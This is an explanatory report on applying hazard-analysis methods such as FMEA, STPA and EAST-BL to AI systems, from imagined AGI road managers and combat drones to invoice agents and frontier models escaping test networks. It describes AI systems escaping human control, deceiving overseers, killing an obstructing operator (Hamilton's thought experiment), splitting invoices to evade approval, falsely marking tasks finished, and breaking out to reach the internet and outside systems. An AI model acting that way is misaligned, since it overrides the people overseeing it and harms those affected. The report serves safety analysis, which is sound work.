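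### A combat aircraft that pursues its goals too well

The group got very different results when it applied another method to another imagined machine. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, studied an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. They used the broken-nodes version of Work Domain Analysis, in which analysts remove items instead of links.

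The analysts found that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other values, or when it became superintelligent and people could no longer manage it, rather than when it performed poorly. In *Summoning the demon?*, Read, Salmon and colleagues also warn of an AGI that becomes too intelligent to manage.

Part of the difference from MILTON probably comes from what the analyst can break. A Work Domain Analysis includes purposes and values as well as equipment. Suppose it describes a combat aircraft with the purpose "destroy assigned targets" and the value "avoid harming civilians". If the analyst removes the value and leaves the purpose, the aircraft pursues its targets regardless of harm to civilians. In EAST-BL, the analyst removes a message, so the aircraft lacks information. The MILTON team also had a Work Domain Analysis, but used it to build the imagined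 world and then broke only the links.

The studies are hard to compare directly because a warplane and a traffic manager have different jobs. It is easy to imagine conflicts between goals and values in an aircraft designed to kill people. Still, anyone who read only one of these studies could be misled about where the danger from AGI lies.

The group combined the two methods in Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, which again examined an AGI-based uncrewed combat aircraft. This study sorted the risks into five categories:

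- **sub-optimal performance**, where the system does its job badly
- **goal alignment**, where its goals conflict with what people want
- **super-intelligence**, where it becomes too capable for people to manage
- **over-control**, where control goes too far
- **enfeeblement**, a term that usually means people losing abilities as they come to depend on a machine

Salmon and colleagues argue that existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks. For the rest, they propose new controls on AGI developers, within the AGI itself, and in the wider system. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* describes a three-year project to design and test controls. It says the wider controls could include regulation, codes of practice and monitoring systems.

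They also claim that conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. This seems too strong for goal alignment, because safety managers have long dealt with factories run for output at the expense of safety, and auditors deal with employees who have aims of their own. Google's quota program also optimized for efficiency at the expense of a critical service, although it had only the goal its engineers gave it. Much of the problem would therefore be familiar, even if a machine that forms new goals would be new.

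The claim is more convincing for super-intelligence. Safety management generally assumes that someone can understand the system well enough to set limits on it and notice when it exceeds them. Managers supervise specialists who know more than they do, but they can usually ask other specialists for a second opinion. They have never supervised a machine that outperforms every available expert.

People can also think of these hazards without a formal method. PC Gamer's *A US Air Force AI drone simulation* recounts US Air Force Colonel Hamilton's conference story about an AI drone that killed its simulated operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking targets. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment. He added that the Air Force had never needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

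He was probably right about that, so a formal analysis should identify more than the general danger. For example, it should help a designer find out who could notice the conflict between the drone and its operator, and what they could do about it in time.

### What came from the method and what came from the reading

The MILTON team built its networks using literature on AGI, including the group's own earlier review, in which McLean and colleagues listed removal from human control as a risk. The same risk also appeared in the MILTON results, but this is not independent evidence that it is real, because the analysts already had it in mind when they decided what information the controllers would need.

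Some of the outcomes also go well beyond what the broken link implies. In one row, the people managing MILTON fail to send it its "objective functions", meaning the goals it should pursue. The recorded outcome is that MILTON may choose its own functions and remove itself from human control. But a machine that received no new goals might equally do nothing or keep pursuing its old ones, and nothing in the network shows that escape is more likely. The idea more likely comes from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the study cites. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent will seek resources and resist being switched off because both help with almost any goal.

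In another row, MILTON doesn't explain its decisions to its controllers. The listed outcome is that they mistrust it and that it may begin to be dishonest with them. Mistrust is a natural result of not explaining decisions, but dishonesty seems more like a possible cause.

In their most dramatic prediction, McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON, as it learns more, will likely recognise how many people the roads kill and recommend eliminating the road transport system. The worry is reasonable, though people could refuse a recommendation. But the prediction comes from thinking about goals in the abstract, much as Hamilton's drone scenario did, and not from a broken link.

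The researchers also calculated which agents were best placed to spread information. Closeness measures how few steps an agent needs to reach the others, and betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two of them. Phone apps and social media scored highly on both. MILTON has no direct link to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so the researchers warn that it might manipulate them through apps and social media, perhaps with a campaign to remove human drivers from the roads.

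The police ranked second of the 33 agents on both measures, ahead of social media. The study doesn't warn that MILTON might work through the police, for instance by using them to take particular drivers off the road, though the numbers would support that warning just as well as the one about social media. The researchers probably wrote about social media because misinformation was already a familiar concern and the calculation gave them a reason to mention it.

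Damage to public relations is the finding most likely to have come from the exercise itself. McLean and colleagues report that earlier research on AGI risk had not identified it, and that 73 of the 363 risks could cause it. If the public isn't told how MILTON is performing against its goals, people may stop trusting it and demand its removal. This danger is much easier to see when analysts have to imagine an AGI managing the roads than when they consider a generic superintelligence with no customers.

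Even here, the number 73 depends heavily on how the team drew the network. They made public relations one of only five main tasks and connected it to all the others, so 7 of the 15 task links begin or end there. Describing the work in enough detail to notice that MILTON would need public support was the useful step, and breaking the links then produced many versions of that point.

### Nobody outside the team checked

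In the MILTON study, the same researchers invented the system, drew its networks, identified the risks and reviewed one another's work. The study acknowledges the lack of outside validation as a limitation and offers two defences. The first is that members of the team developed EAST and its broken-links version, and that the team has extensive experience in road safety. The second is that the team knows of no AGI for road management under development, so no experts on such a system exist.

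The first defence supports the claim that the analysts applied the method correctly, but not that the method gives correct results. Other reviewers would also be more sceptical of the method than the people who created it. The second defence is true, but outsiders could still have checked a good deal of the work. Traffic engineers could have judged whether the five tasks and 41 kinds of information made sense, and AI researchers could have questioned the inference from missing goals to escape.

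A second team could also have broken the same links without seeing the first team's answers. The two hospital teams that ran separate FMEAs shared only about a third of their failure modes, even though they were studying everyday work. Analysts of an imaginary system might agree even less, especially about outcomes that involve an AGI's motives. If they did agree, that would show the results come from the procedure rather than from one analyst's interpretation.

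Testing the predictions against reality is harder but possible. Researchers could assess the risks of an existing technology using only documents written before it arrived, then compare their predictions with what happened. Mobile phones would be a good choice because McLean and colleagues cite them as an example of authorities being slow to address a technology's risks on the roads. The analysts would find it difficult to avoid hindsight with something as familiar as a phone.

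The study also leaves out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, such as cyber-attacks, which is a large omission for a system that communicates through phone apps and social media. The researchers explain that they were studying information that fails to arrive rather than how information is transmitted.

### The year 2050 in 2026

McLean and colleagues chose 2050 because surveys and expert assessments from 2011 and 2016 put the arrival of AGI between 2040 and 2070. In 2023, some specialists in their own field, human factors, doubted that AGI was possible at all, while others thought it possible but distant. The MILTON study described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as showing glimpses of reasoning and creativity.

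By late 2026, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and handled day-long programming jobs. Whether this counts as AGI depends on how many kinds of task the definition requires, but 2040 now looks late as an estimate of when AGI could first arrive. A government might still take until 2050 to put an AGI in charge of its roads, because doing so would require sensors, laws and public consent as well as a capable model.

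If AGI arrived earlier than the study assumed, parts of its imagined world would be out of date. The MILTON team assumed a government-owned system built for one purpose, whose managers give it a set of objective functions. Companies now train general-purpose models and sell access to them, and customers instruct them in ordinary language. A state that wanted a system like MILTON today might well rent one. The analyst would then have to add the model's developer as an agent and ask what happens when the developer changes the model without telling the road authority. The study's 33 agents include vehicle manufacturers, insurers and freight companies, but no AI company.

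Combat aircraft are closer to the group's scenario. In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled Brontanax, an autonomous uncrewed aircraft for electronic warfare and precision strikes, at the Farnborough Airshow. The OECD's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax* (2026) lists it as a possible source of future harm, with no harm so far. Brontanax uses AI, but it is far from being an AGI that might outgrow its supervisors. However, its designers know what information it receives, and military staff will have to work with it, so an analyst could ask them whether the description is right.

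## What have these methods found in AI products and agents?

An analyst studying a real AI product can question its developers, read its logs and run tests. The first analysts to do this studied fairly limited systems.

### Early work on code and pictures

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained to write computer code. The paper that announced it, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), included a hazard analysis. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explains how the team did that analysis.

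The team began by testing what Codex could do. Risk assessors usually know a system's capacities and limits before they start, but nobody knew them for Codex. The tests showed that it could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It could write a single function but not design a large program.

The team also found the usual severity categories too narrow for a language model, so it added incitement, discrimination and serious errors of judgement caused by false information. It rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A table then gave the decision for each combination, from stopping operations at once to accepting the risk without review.

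One hazard was that Codex might help malicious groups build weapons. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex was too weak to help much. It then proposed limits on how heavily people could use the model, and lowered the severity, changing the rating to 3E. But such limits would make a weapon harder to build, not less deadly, so they should have lowered the probability, which was already at the bottom of its scale. The change had no practical effect, because in the table both ratings are acceptable with management review.

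The "improbable" rating was only as reliable as the tests behind it. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk could grow as the model advanced, and recommended testing throughout the product's life. Today's agents program far better, so an analyst could not reuse the 2021 rating.

OpenAI's team did not compare its results with an earlier list, so it is hard to say which hazards the procedure itself uncovered. One of the less obvious hazards was that Codex tended to continue flawed code with more flawed code, so a programmer's small mistake could grow into a larger fault.

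Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University, has led several studies of FMEA and STPA for machine learning. The first, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), drew on interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI. The researchers explained both methods and asked for first reactions. They concluded that the methods could give this work a structure it lacked, but would be difficult to fit into a fast-moving industry.

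Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then applied both FMEA and STPA to image generators, which produce a picture from a written description. They used each method at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the generator with filters for adult content, and artists' use of the finished product. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

For the first stage, the researchers listed six steps that filter the training data and asked how each could do too little, too much or something unintended. This gave 22 failure modes, one of which was new as far as they knew. In that one, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove English words that are recent or used mainly by particular social groups. The generator could then fail to recognize the vocabulary of artists from those groups.

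The STPA found the same problem, as well as failures between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send their filtering rules to the product team too late for anyone to apply them. Testing the finished model could reveal the unfiltered pictures but not the delay that caused them.

Rismani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They did the analyses themselves, using public documents, interviews with eight industry experts and workshops with 15 artists. They did not establish whether either problem had occurred in a real product.

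A later study, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), applied STPA to a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a system that chooses insulin doses, and image generators used for storyboards. It concluded that the steps of STPA work for all three but need different adjustments. The sepsis program uses a simple statistical model that people can inspect, and a doctor makes the final decision. The insulin system is meant to act without a person's approval. With image generators, people disagree about what counts as harm, so an analyst must put more effort into choosing which losses to consider.

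### An accounting agent that found nothing

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used severity levels from safety engineering to sort warnings about a working agent. The agent was for auditors who look for bills that a company owes but has not recorded. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, which sells this kind of monitoring, so they have an interest in showing that it is useful.

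The researchers generated 120 bundles of documents, each for an invented manufacturing company. A bundle held ten documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean, and each of the other 100 contained one planted error. There were five types of error:

- a wrong total
- a wrong unit price
- quantities that did not match
- supplier details that did not match
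- dates in an impossible order

Each type came in four levels of difficulty. The agent also processed clean versions of the 100 faulty cases, which brought the total to 220 runs.

The researchers expected the monitoring data to differ between the clean and faulty runs, but found no difference. They already knew that the agent had two defects. It recognised each document's type on first reading but did not pass this information on, so the next stage treated every document as an invoice. The stage that was supposed to compare documents with one another received none. The agent therefore reported "pass" for every comparison and no findings for any document.

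An auditor who saw only those reports would have thought the accounts were in order. In both defects, information fails to arrive. Analysts using EAST-BL look for this kind of failure by breaking links, and one who broke the link carrying the document type would have had a good chance of predicting the first defect on paper.

Separate monitoring software examined the agent's logs and produced 10,453 findings. The researchers sorted them into four severity levels adapted from a US military standard. People must review findings in the top two levels, "catastrophic" and "critical". Software tracks "marginal" findings, and people occasionally sample them. "Negligible" findings need little or no attention. The full method also considers probability and exposure, but this test used only severity.

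| Finding | Number | Severity | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted data did not fit the document | 10,057 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Other irregularities in extraction or timing | 153 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Fewer documents processed than expected | 220 | Critical | People |
| Unusually incomplete extraction compared with other runs | 23 | Critical | People |

People would have had to read 243 findings instead of 10,453, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of the 243 were false alarms. The test software had counted hidden files that Macs create as documents, so it expected 20 documents in each bundle instead of ten. Boston and colleagues disclose this and note that without the false alarms the reduction would be 445-fold.

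A shorter list of findings is useful only if it contains the right ones, and here the monitoring software left out important ones. The 10,057 findings in the first row arose because the agent treated every document as an invoice, one of the two defects that made it useless. The software labelled these findings marginal, defined as "degraded but usable results", and sent them to a queue that nobody had to read. By the researchers' own definitions, they should have been labelled critical because the agent was missing significant errors.

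This happened because the researchers had given each monitor a suggested severity in advance. The sorting was consistent, but it could only be as good as those judgements. In an ordinary FMEA, the analyst would trace the effect of the wrong document type to the end of the job and see that the auditor gets a worthless report.

Boston and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should repair the connections between an agent's parts before measuring how well it catches errors. They tested only one agent with two known defects, and acknowledge that the later stages of their approach, in which monitoring would detect the agent's individual mistakes, are still predictions.

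### Four levels of failure

In the accounting agent, the serious failures lay in the connections around the language model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a form of FMEA that covers such failures. Their AI-FMEA sorts failures into four levels, shown here with invented examples from the invoice job:

| Level | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or a tool | The agent misreads the amount on a scanned invoice |
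| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of observing, deciding, acting and checking | The agent keeps retrying a payment because the bank's confirmation is late |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's respect for its limits | The agent asks a supplier to split a bill so that no manager will see it |
| 4. Network and governance | The links between agents, or the organisation's oversight | One agent summarises an invoice for another and leaves out the new bank details |

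For the split invoices, the analyst asks at level 2 whether the agent carried out its checks, and it did. At level 3, the analyst asks whether the agent's actions stayed within what the company had authorised. If the limit applies to purchases, they did not, and the analyst finds a problem that did not show at level 2.

The AI-FMEA worksheet lists 12 failure modes, each with its level, typical causes, warning signs and controls. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions, and one warning sign is an attempt to delete something. The controls include a separate program that must approve each action and a way to undo it. The published worksheet has no ratings, so it avoids the problems of the risk priority number, but teams can't use it to decide which failure mode to address first.

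One incident can belong to several levels. In some recent tests of agents' hacking abilities, agents got out of the test environment and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues assign these escapes to all four levels, because the agent found a way out, ignored the point where it should have stopped, acted without authority, and was weakly overseen. Classifying incidents this way helps an analyst think of four kinds of remedy, but it would be a poor basis for statistics because a single escape could be counted at all four levels.

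### Failure, repair and exposure

Pan and colleagues argue that the established methods still apply to AI, but that engineers must reinterpret several of their terms. Failure has to include bad processes as well as bad results. They count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning may produce a wrong action next time. An agent succeeds, in their view, if it notices that it cannot support a conclusion and asks a person for help. They acknowledge the difficulty that a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer.

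Replacing a worn relay with an identical one restores the system that passed its tests, but retraining a model, rewriting its instructions or narrowing its permissions creates a somewhat different system, so the old test results may no longer hold. Pan and colleagues recommend recording each change as a repair, retesting whatever it affects, and comparing the failure rates before and after.

Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. For a car it can be miles driven, and for an agent it might be hours of work or the number of tool uses. Pan and colleagues show why exposure matters, using records from self-driving cars that four companies tested on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report disengagements, which are occasions when a car left self-driving mode.

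| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's cars drove about 98,000 miles and disengaged seven times as often per mile as Waymo's.

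To estimate the monthly change, Pan and colleagues used the model

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and β shows whether it is rising or falling. For Cruise, β is −0.072, and e^−0.072 is 0.93, so the rate fell by about 7 per cent a month.

The simplest version of this model assumes that disengagements happen independently, but Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that assumption allows. To account for this, Pan and colleagues increased Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. That is large compared with its β of −0.021, so Waymo's apparent improvement could be due to chance. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear. The change at Zoox was too small to distinguish from zero.

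A company can use these figures to check whether its own cars are improving, but they don't show which company's cars were safest. They count disengagements rather than crashes, and they leave out cases where a car does something dangerous and nobody takes over. The companies may also have driven on different kinds of road.

Pan and colleagues found no comparable public, long-term records of both how often AI agents fail in real use and how much they are used. Collections of incident reports describe failures but not how often the systems were used without failing. A company with an invoice agent can better estimate how often it fails, because the company knows how many invoices the agent has handled. Five double payments in 500 invoices would justify a much higher occurrence rating than five in 50,000.

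### A catalogue of faults in agent software

An FMEA team also needs to know which failures to expect, and some evidence on this now exists. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 problem reports and corrections from 40 publicly available software projects for building or running agents. They read a sample of 385 faults and sorted them into 34 types in four groups, though the published group totals add up to 370.

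| Group | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | An agent does not stop because the rule for ending its work is wrong |
| Context and memory | 67 | A program crashes because it receives nothing where it expects a pair of values |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | An agent's software sends a database a request in a form it does not accept |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | An agent cannot be installed on Windows because it needs a component that does not run there |

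The most common cause, at 28 per cent, was mismatched data formats. Language models produce loosely structured text, while the programs that receive it often require an exact format. The next most common, at 22 per cent, was a change in other software the agent relied on. An analyst could add both to a worksheet for the invoice agent. For example, if the bank changed the format of its confirmations, the agent might read a successful payment as a failed one and pay again.

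Shah and colleagues also asked 145 agent developers to judge the catalogue. About 84 per cent said it covered the faults they had met. Some suggested additions, including coordination problems between agents.

The shares in the catalogue give a rough estimate of the fraction of failures that take a particular form, which is one number in the Department of Defense's criticality formula. But the failure rate can't be estimated from the catalogue, because it doesn't record how much people used the software.

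The sample also over-represents faults that stop a program, because developers notice and report crashes, whereas an agent that splits an invoice produces no error message. Strange behaviour by the agent made up only about 7 per cent of recorded symptoms. Most of the sample came from frameworks, the general software on which developers build agents, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications. A company could therefore use the catalogue to find weaknesses in the software around its agent, but would learn much less about what the agent might choose to do.

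Even so, this is better evidence than many lists of agent failures offer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents and lists 12 kinds of failure, each rated "critical" or "high" for severity. The paper acknowledges that the ratings are "author-assigned illustrative assessments". Because no entry falls below "high", the ratings give a team little help in deciding what to fix first. Some are also debatable. Sending spam to get more replies is rated critical, while deleting files still in use is rated only high, although deleted files may be harder to recover from than unwanted email.

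Such a list can still remind a team of failures that developers rarely report, like an agent marking a task as finished without doing it. But if someone copies the ratings into a worksheet, readers may mistake them for measurements.

### A drone in the wind

STPA requires a list of commands, though not failure rates. Listing them is a problem for systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A conventional drone might have separate programs for planning a route and avoiding obstacles, so an analyst can examine the commands that pass between them. A drone trained by reinforcement learning may have one neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements, leaving no such commands to examine.

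In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) deal with this by dividing the mission instead of the controller. They trained a simulated delivery drone and split its flight into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then treated "avoid the obstacle" as a single command and asked the usual STPA questions about how it could go wrong. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when nothing is there, react too late, or turn too little.

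To find out when these things would happen, the researchers ran experiments. They flew the drone past a tree at different wind speeds:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, 90 per cent of flights succeeded. The researchers attributed most of the failures in wind to turns that were too weak or too strong.

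An ordinary wind test would have produced the same table, but the STPA gave the researchers a clearer idea of what else to look for. At the start, they had defined coming within 25 centimetres of an obstacle as a hazard. When they checked the flights around a single tree in still air, they found that the drone had sometimes come closer than that, which they would have missed if they had counted only successful flights, because all 20 succeeded.

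It is harder to accept their conclusion that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. The hazard they had defined occurred even with no wind, and one flight in 20 failed at 4.5 metres per second. Twenty flights are also too few to establish safety, because a drone that fails on one flight in ten on average would still complete 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time.

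Senczyszyn and colleagues propose retraining the drone in gradually stronger winds and penalising it for flying too close to obstacles. They added these stages to the training but did not report the results, so it is unknown whether the changes worked. They also acknowledge that their simulation may differ from real flight and that their tests may miss rare failures.

### Turning a hazard into a rule

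When an agent acts through software tools, an analyst can sometimes block an unsafe action without knowing why the agent would attempt it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a person's calendar. The agent has one tool to list events, one to change an event and one to send an email.

In their example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the colleagues involved. There is no attacker, and each tool works properly.

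Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems. They list the people affected and what each of them values, then turn the values into losses. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The colleagues value knowing about changes, so a late notice is a loss. From these they derive two requirements, and then two rules that a computer can check:

- An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
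- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each person attending.

A separate program would check every tool call before it takes effect. It would block forbidden actions, enforce required ones, allow safe ones, and ask the user about doubtful cases. These decisions depend on which information is private, so Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their data using an extended version of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

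The researchers tested the rules only in a mathematical model, written in a language called Alloy. Alloy's software checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private information when the model left out the rules. Once the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. They have not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls.

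The rules would work even if the agent misunderstood its instructions, but the guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. If a calendar labels the medical appointment as public, the rules allow the email and the leak happens anyway.

The same approach would suit the invoice agent. An analyst could start from the hazard of paying for a large purchase without approval and write the rule "block any payment that takes the total for an order above 10,000 dollars, unless a manager has approved that order". This rule would stop the third of the three split invoices, whatever the agent's reason for splitting them.

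Doshi and colleagues restrict their proposal to agents with a specific task. They argue that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because their scope is too wide for anyone to state precisely what safe behaviour requires. The company can write a rule about payments because it knows what its payments are for, but it would have far more trouble writing the rules for an agent told to improve the business.

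## Can a system be assessed when its capabilities and goals are uncertain?

The main argument against using formal methods on advanced AI is that an analyst needs a description of the system, and the description of a general-purpose model has gaps. An agent told to improve a business, for example, might renegotiate contracts, rewrite the company's software or start emailing customers, and nobody could list in advance everything it might try. Testing fills these gaps only partly, so the analysis may leave out the dangers that matter most. The assessment of an imagined AGI avoided this problem because the researchers invented the description, which someone assessing a real model can't do.

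### Gaps in the description

An analyst who uses FMEA or HAZOP starts from what the system is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it is hard to say what counts as a failure. A model that writes a program to break into a computer may be helping a security tester or an attacker, and the analyst can't judge the output without knowing who asked for it and why. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests writing a separate profile for each area of use, such as finance or healthcare. These profiles give the model a function in each area, but they cover only the uses that somebody lists. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

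The system's boundary moves whenever someone connects the model to a new tool. If the invoice company gave its agent access to the staff calendar, the agent could see when nobody would be reviewing its payments, so managers' holidays would become part of the system. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that there is no standard way to list everything a model depends on or to identify who is responsible for each connection. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system over the internet. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that an outside testing company had caused this by making a mistake in the set-up. An analyst who had drawn the boundary around Meta's own computers would have left out the testing company's set-up, where the mistake occurred.

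There is also no useful parts list for a language model, because nobody can say what each part does. Ziosi and colleagues describe a proposal to list other things instead, such as the model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and what its surroundings allow it to do. This gives a team some items to assess, but nobody has a full list of the model's capabilities.

Goals are uncertain because developers do not write them into a model. They reward some outputs during training, and the model may learn to pursue something other than what they intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes two ways this can happen. The developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, or they may reward the right thing while the model learns another goal that earns the same reward. For example,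 a company might reward an invoice agent for paying on time, and the agent might learn to get invoices past the checks. In tests with simple invoices, the agent would behave the same way with either goal.

A model's tendencies can also change from one version to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that others rely on.

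### Descriptions that expired

Even a good description of a system's capabilities may soon be out of date. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Eight months before, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get all the way through a much easier network, and AISI recorded that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

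Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about 50 dollars of computing. But the test favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Suppose that in early 2026 a company with a similar network had written an FMEA row for "AI model breaks in without human help" and rated its occurrence as 1 because no model could do it. By December that reason no longer held, although nobody had changed the network. The correct new rating is unclear, since real companies have defenders and public models have safeguards. To justify a 1, the analyst would now need evidence about those defenders and safeguards, which the old row did not require. The UK's National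 Cyber Security Centre has called on organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

A rating also depends on which test the analyst reads. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gives a somewhat more reassuring picture of one of the same models. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges that Irregular labels Hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the Elite ones. The less reassuring results came from different tests, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Irregular's difficulty labels are also an uncertain guide, because GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly from 14 per cent on Easy challenges to 15 per cent on Medium and 17 per cent on Hard.

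OpenAI had a different problem when one of its boundaries turned out to be wrong. It was training a research model to search a stored copy of the web, and the model was supposed to have no connection to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 the model reached the live internet and used a public chatbot service.

OpenAI had a safety case for this work, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to OpenAI, the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions.

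The incident left the assessment with missing hazards as well as a rating that was slightly too low. An analyst who accepts that a model has no internet access has no reason to include hazards involving outside systems. Once that assumption fails, the analyst has to add other people who could be harmed, such as the chatbot's owner and users, and other routes by which information could enter or leave the training run.

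During tests of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. An analyst whose diagram stops at the test environment will miss this kind of harm, whether or not the model is deliberately evading its controls.

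### Describing access instead of aims

An analyst can describe an AI agent by what it is permitted and able to access or change, without describing its goals. Banks do something similar with clerks, whose intentions they don't know. They check the background of new staff, but they also limit what each clerk can do, which limits how much a dishonest one can steal.

The analyst can do a good deal of useful work without knowing the invoice agent's goals. They would list the bank's payment tool, the accounts, the order records and the email account, then consider the worst use of each. If the bank caps the agent's payments at 50,000 dollars a day, the company knows the most it can lose in a day through that tool, whatever the agent is trying to do. The rules that Doshi and colleagues wrote for a calendar agent also block a forbidden email regardless of why the agent would send it.

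Unknown capabilities are harder to deal with. An engineer can check a permission by examining the bank's software, but what the agent can do with it depends on the agent's capabilities. The list would include "can email suppliers". This looks harmless if the analyst imagines the agent asking for a missing invoice number, but the agent that persuaded a supplier to split a bill needed no other permission. An agent that can send email can get recipients to do anything they will agree to, and a more persuasive model will get them to agree to more.

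Limits on clerks work partly because human abilities fall within a familiar range. A bank can assume that a clerk won't read every file in the building in one afternoon. With AI, even specialists have misjudged the range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a threat-modelled network, meaning that people had worked through how an attacker might get in. They had also reviewed its security design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in, but the models found one. The setup error makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the models' skill, but according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

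One response is to assume that the agent can do anything an expert attacker with the same access could do. This is a sensible default, and it would have made OpenAI's assumption about the internet look doubtful from the start. But it would also rule out arrangements that many companies want, such as an agent that installs its own software. The assumption also stops being cautious once models can find attacks that experts would miss.

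### Hazards without a theory of goals

A hazard is a state of the system, so an analyst can name one without explaining what would cause it. "A payment that the company does not owe is under way" describes a hazard whether the cause is a forger, a software fault or the agent's own scheme. For OpenAI's training run, the analyst could have written "the model is connected to the live internet", and then asked practical questions, such as who would notice the connection and how quickly they could cut it.

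Barrett and colleagues take this approach to loss of control. The STAMP in their title is the theory of accidents behind STPA. They quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They also quote the International AI Safety Report, which adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. Under the EU's definition, a company could lose control for an hour and then recover it. Barrett and colleagues note that some writers count loss of control as a harm in itself, but treating it as a hazard is more useful because the company then has something to detect and reverse before anyone gets hurt.

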